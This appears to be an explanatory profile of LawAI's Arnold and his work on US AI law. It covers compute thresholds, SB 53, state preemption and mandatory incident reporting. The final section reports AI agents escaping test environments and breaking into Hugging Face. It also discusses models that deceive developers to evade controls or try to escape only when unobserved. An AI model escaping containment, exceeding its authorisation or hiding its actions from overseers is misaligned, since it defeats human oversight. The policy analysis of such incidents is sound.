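Arnold and Bernardo expected three objections to updating and suggested a response to each. Companies would fear sudden changes, so they suggested reviews on a fixed schedule. Legislators would fear that an agency might extend the law to ordinary chatbots, so they suggested a clause stating which models the law is meant to reach. State agencies might lack the expertise, so they suggested a designated body with enough staff, data and outside advice. Lawmakers could also exempt small businesses, put lighter duties on some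 developers, or stop applying the law to a model that had caused no trouble after months of use. They generally favored exempting open-source models for the time being, as long as the state could revisit the exemption if the risks grew.

They appear to have made one mistake, writing that the final draft of SB 1047 had no way to update its definition apart from an inflation adjustment. The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from 2027, as the paper Arnold had co-written seven months earlier explains. The agency could not have changed the cost threshold.

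The final California report is consistent with much of their advice. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that compute should not be the only test and may work best as an initial filter, and that policymakers need a way to change both the numbers and the metrics. It is hard to credit the comments for this, because Arnold and Bernardo had praised the draft for already accepting the need for updates, and the working group summarised the more than 60 submissions it received without naming who sent them. The group did not add the four criteria they proposed for choosing a threshold, such as how easily a company could get around the threshold, to its own three.

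SB 53 follows the advice only in part. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, at more than 10^26 operations including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, which gives the state the regular reviews and designated body that Arnold and Bernardo asked for. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and each change will need a new statute, so California won't have the quick updates they also wanted. The European Commission, by contrast, can itself change the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

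### Co-authors and other work

His most frequent co-author is Bullock, who is listed first on all three works they wrote as a pair or with a larger group on a single subject. Cullen O'Keefe, a founding member of LPP, is now LawAI's Director of Research, according to his newsletter, *Jural Networks*.

| Co-author | Who they are | Written with Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie Bullock | LawAI researcher on US law | Existing-authorities memo, definitions paper, whistleblower comments |
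| Suzanne Van Arsdale | Co-author of the 2023 primer on defining "frontier AI"; helped with Arnold's Senate statement | Existing-authorities memo, definitions paper |
| Christoph Winter | Legal scholar who led LPP at its launch | Existing-authorities memo, definitions paper |
| Matthijs Maas | Author of a 2025 book on global AI governance | Existing-authorities memo |
| Cullen O'Keefe | LawAI's Director of Research | Definitions paper |
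| Sarah Bernardo | Member of LawAI's staff in 2025 | Scoping comments |
| Gabriel Weil | Legal scholar who favors strict liability for advanced AI | Liability comments |

LawAI also lists Arnold as the fifth author of *Building AI Surge Capacity*, an October 2025 report on bringing technical experts into government during national security crises involving AI. Cara Labrador is the first author. The 2024 memo touched on the same problem, noting that the Defense Production Act lets agencies train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, but that no such reserve was active and the program had been poorly funded and managed since the Cold War.

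None of the research articles, reports or commentaries that LawAI listed from January to May 2026 carries his name.

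## What does his job at LawAI involve now?

Arnold heads the LawAI team that works on US law. His title seems to have changed from Director of US Policy to Managing Director of US Law & Policy in the summer of 2026. He had the old title by January 2025, and it still appears in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in May 2026. The earliest known use of the new title is in a LawAI (2026) post about an event on August 24. The co-host still introduced him by the old title in CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), so the change was probably recent. It isn't clear whether his duties also changed.

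### LawAI and its US team

LawAI has three research teams under its director, Christoph Winter. Arnold's team covers the United States. The EU Law team works mainly on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Legal Frontiers works on longer-term ideas, such as designing AI systems to refuse illegal actions. LawAI had about six core staff in 2022 and grew from 20 to 28 during 2025. It expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, which would mean about 42 people.

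The US team researches three areas, all of which Arnold had worked on before: the powers agencies already have and the new ones they need, the use of computing power as a basis for regulation, and liability and insurance. The team published seven works in 2025. LawAI's annual report features four of the team's publications, and Arnold's name is on two of them.

The team also advises people who write laws. In 2025 it drafted model legislation and regulations, reviewed proposed policies, and briefed state and federal legislative staff on specific legal questions. LawAI says the team also helps companies, think tanks and advocacy groups think about and draft laws and policies, but it gives less detail about that work. It calls the team a "go-to resource" for policymakers, industry and civil society. That claim is hard to check because LawAI doesn't name the legislatures or companies it advised,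 or the bills it worked on.

### The GAO panel on privacy

Some of Arnold's advice to government is on the public record. From January 13 to 15, 2025, he sat on an online panel of 12 experts on AI and privacy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, chose three members each from government, universities, nongovernmental organisations and private companies. The other panelists included the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

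GAO published the panel's findings in *Artificial Intelligence* on March 26, 2026. It drew 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges from the discussion. One risk is that data people gave for one purpose, such as medical care, is used to train an AI model for another. One challenge is testing a model that handles sensitive data without exposing that data. GAO credits all of this to the experts as a group, so there is no way to tell what Arnold contributed.

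GAO then checked whether the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues AI guidance to federal agencies, had dealt with 10 of the 13 challenges, leaving out three that OMB couldn't be expected to fix, such as gaps in privacy law. OMB's guidance fully addressed two, staff skills and the difficulty of using AI on a large scale with privacy protections, and partly addressed the other eight. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on those eight challenges. OMB did not comment, and GAO cannot make it comply. The experts met in January, so they could not have been criticising two of the five documents GAO assessed, which dated from April 2025, after the change of administration.

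### The dispute over state AI laws

Much of the team's work in 2025 concerned federal preemption of state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget reconciliation bill containing a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. The Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule limits them to budget matters, and LawAI argued that the moratorium raised significant problems under that rule. The team also briefed congressional staff on the broadband grants that became tied to the moratorium and on the risk of lawsuits against states. Arnold and Bullock published a commentary on a late amendment, this time with Arnold's name first. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so it is hard to credit any one adviser with the result.

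The amendment dealt with an exception for "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI. Experts disagree about what the phrase covers, as Bullock explained in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it regulates AI companies specifically. A Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices from imitation is harder to classify, since it covers any technology but legislators passed it because of AI. The exception would matter for the liability rules Arnold has proposed, because it would probably protect ordinary negligence law but not a state statute making AI developers strictly liable.

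On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president generally can't override state law alone, and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order did not claim to. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also directed agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws.

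Bullock expected lawsuits against the best-known state laws to fail. One of the government's theories was that these laws burden trade between states too heavily, but in 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives this objection unless it deliberately favors local businesses over outsiders. Bullock thought the threat to grants could work better, particularly in smaller conservative states that need the money more than California or New York does.

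Arnold spoke to CNN, the Financial Times, Politico and NBC about the order and the administration's authority to issue it. LawAI lists the interviews but does not quote him. His clearest statement on preemption is still his 2023 request for a savings clause. The clause would protect state tort claims, but the request leaves open how far Congress should override other state AI laws.

Bullock (2025) went much further into that question in *AI Federalism*, arguing that Congress should override state AI laws gradually, one narrow category at a time, after deciding what federal policy it wants. His evidence is mainly historical. Cities were the main regulators of electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress passed a major statute in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Nobody could have worked out that division of powers a few years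 after the first homes had electric light. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it overrode state rules on fares, routes and services, but not state laws on matters such as damaged luggage.

He concluded, for example, that a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers could override state laws on the same subject, but should not also override state laws on self-driving cars. Congress can also choose to leave an area unregulated, he argued, but it should do so openly and for a category of law it understands. He suggested that preemption might last only two years at a time. He wrote that even three could be too long, since ChatGPT had not come out three years earlier.

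Supporters of one national rule point out that AI companies operate across the whole country. Trump wrote that "You can't expect a company to get 50 Approvals" whenever it wants to do something, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). The industry group NetChoice added that interstate commerce is properly a federal matter. A White House official warned that state regulation "could cripple the industry", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). If a company can't easily build a different model for each state, the strictest state may in effect set the rule for everyone.

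Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, and that bad early rules can be hard to undo. But he wrote that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on AI companies, and that a broad ban would remove laws that Congress could use to learn what works.

The weakness in his plan is that it needs Congress to legislate repeatedly, and he says himself that Congress may not manage to do so even once. If it doesn't, companies could face conflicting state laws for years, so they have a reason to take broad preemption whenever they can get it. Bullock answers that Congress would have even less reason to write federal rules once the state laws were gone. He also thinks that blocking states from regulating while the risks grow could lead to harsher regulation later.

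### Incident reporting

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments or taking other unauthorised actions. In one case, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On August 24, LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an event on how the government should respond. Arnold was on a panel with Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Matt Pearl of CSIS.

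In a statement about the event, Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases, and more visibility into the AI systems companies use internally. He also wanted the government to work out its response before the next major incident. In 2023 he had called for a duty to report harm from models after release, but one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was built on an unreleased model.

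States already require some reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and both laws define it the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena argued that even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify.

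Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face case might meet the first two conditions, although it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They were most doubtful that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The company has to report an incident only if these conditions apply, but officials would often need a report to find out whether they do.

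Arnold and Llerena wanted developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, even if no harm resulted, along with other events likely to change the government's view of the risks. Existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. In the Hugging Face case, officials would not learn from that how secure the test environment was or how long OpenAI took to notice the break-in. Arnold and Llerena therefore wanted agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the reporting rules. They suggested that a company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and a full report later.

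They also wanted states to pass reports to federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. Some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI, which would make it harder to prepare the kind of response Arnold asked for in August. This fits the strategy LawAI calls "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later.

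One argument against mandatory reporting is that it can penalize companies for testing more. Suppose two developers have equally risky models, and one runs 1,000 tests and finds ten escapes while the other runs 100 tests and finds one. The more careful developer has ten times as much to report. Arnold and Llerena suggested setting minimum requirements for testing and letting companies combine their reports anonymously. Minimum requirements would help, but investigators can't do much with an anonymous report, so anonymous reporting would have to exclude the most serious incidents.

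Companies may also fear what the government will do with a report, since the export restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 reportedly began with a warning about its safeguards. The August panel discussed how to prevent abuse of a reporting system, according to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. Arnold and Llerena proposed clear confidentiality rules, which would protect trade secrets but not stop an agency from overreacting.

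A voluntary system might avoid some of these problems. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a national hub where AI developers and others could voluntarily report incidents to the federal government. The disclosures of 2026 show that companies sometimes come forward, but OpenAI did so five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Arnold and Llerena object that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny.

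Even a mandatory system could give a false sense of safety. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a federal reporting bill, supports mandatory reporting but notes that reports of escapes could fall either because a developer has trained a model to stop trying or because the model now tries only when unobserved. Officials who see only the reports can't tell which has happened. Access to companies' internal systems, which Arnold also asked for, would give them a better chance of finding out, though a model that can hide its attempts from its developer may be able to hide them from an inspector too.
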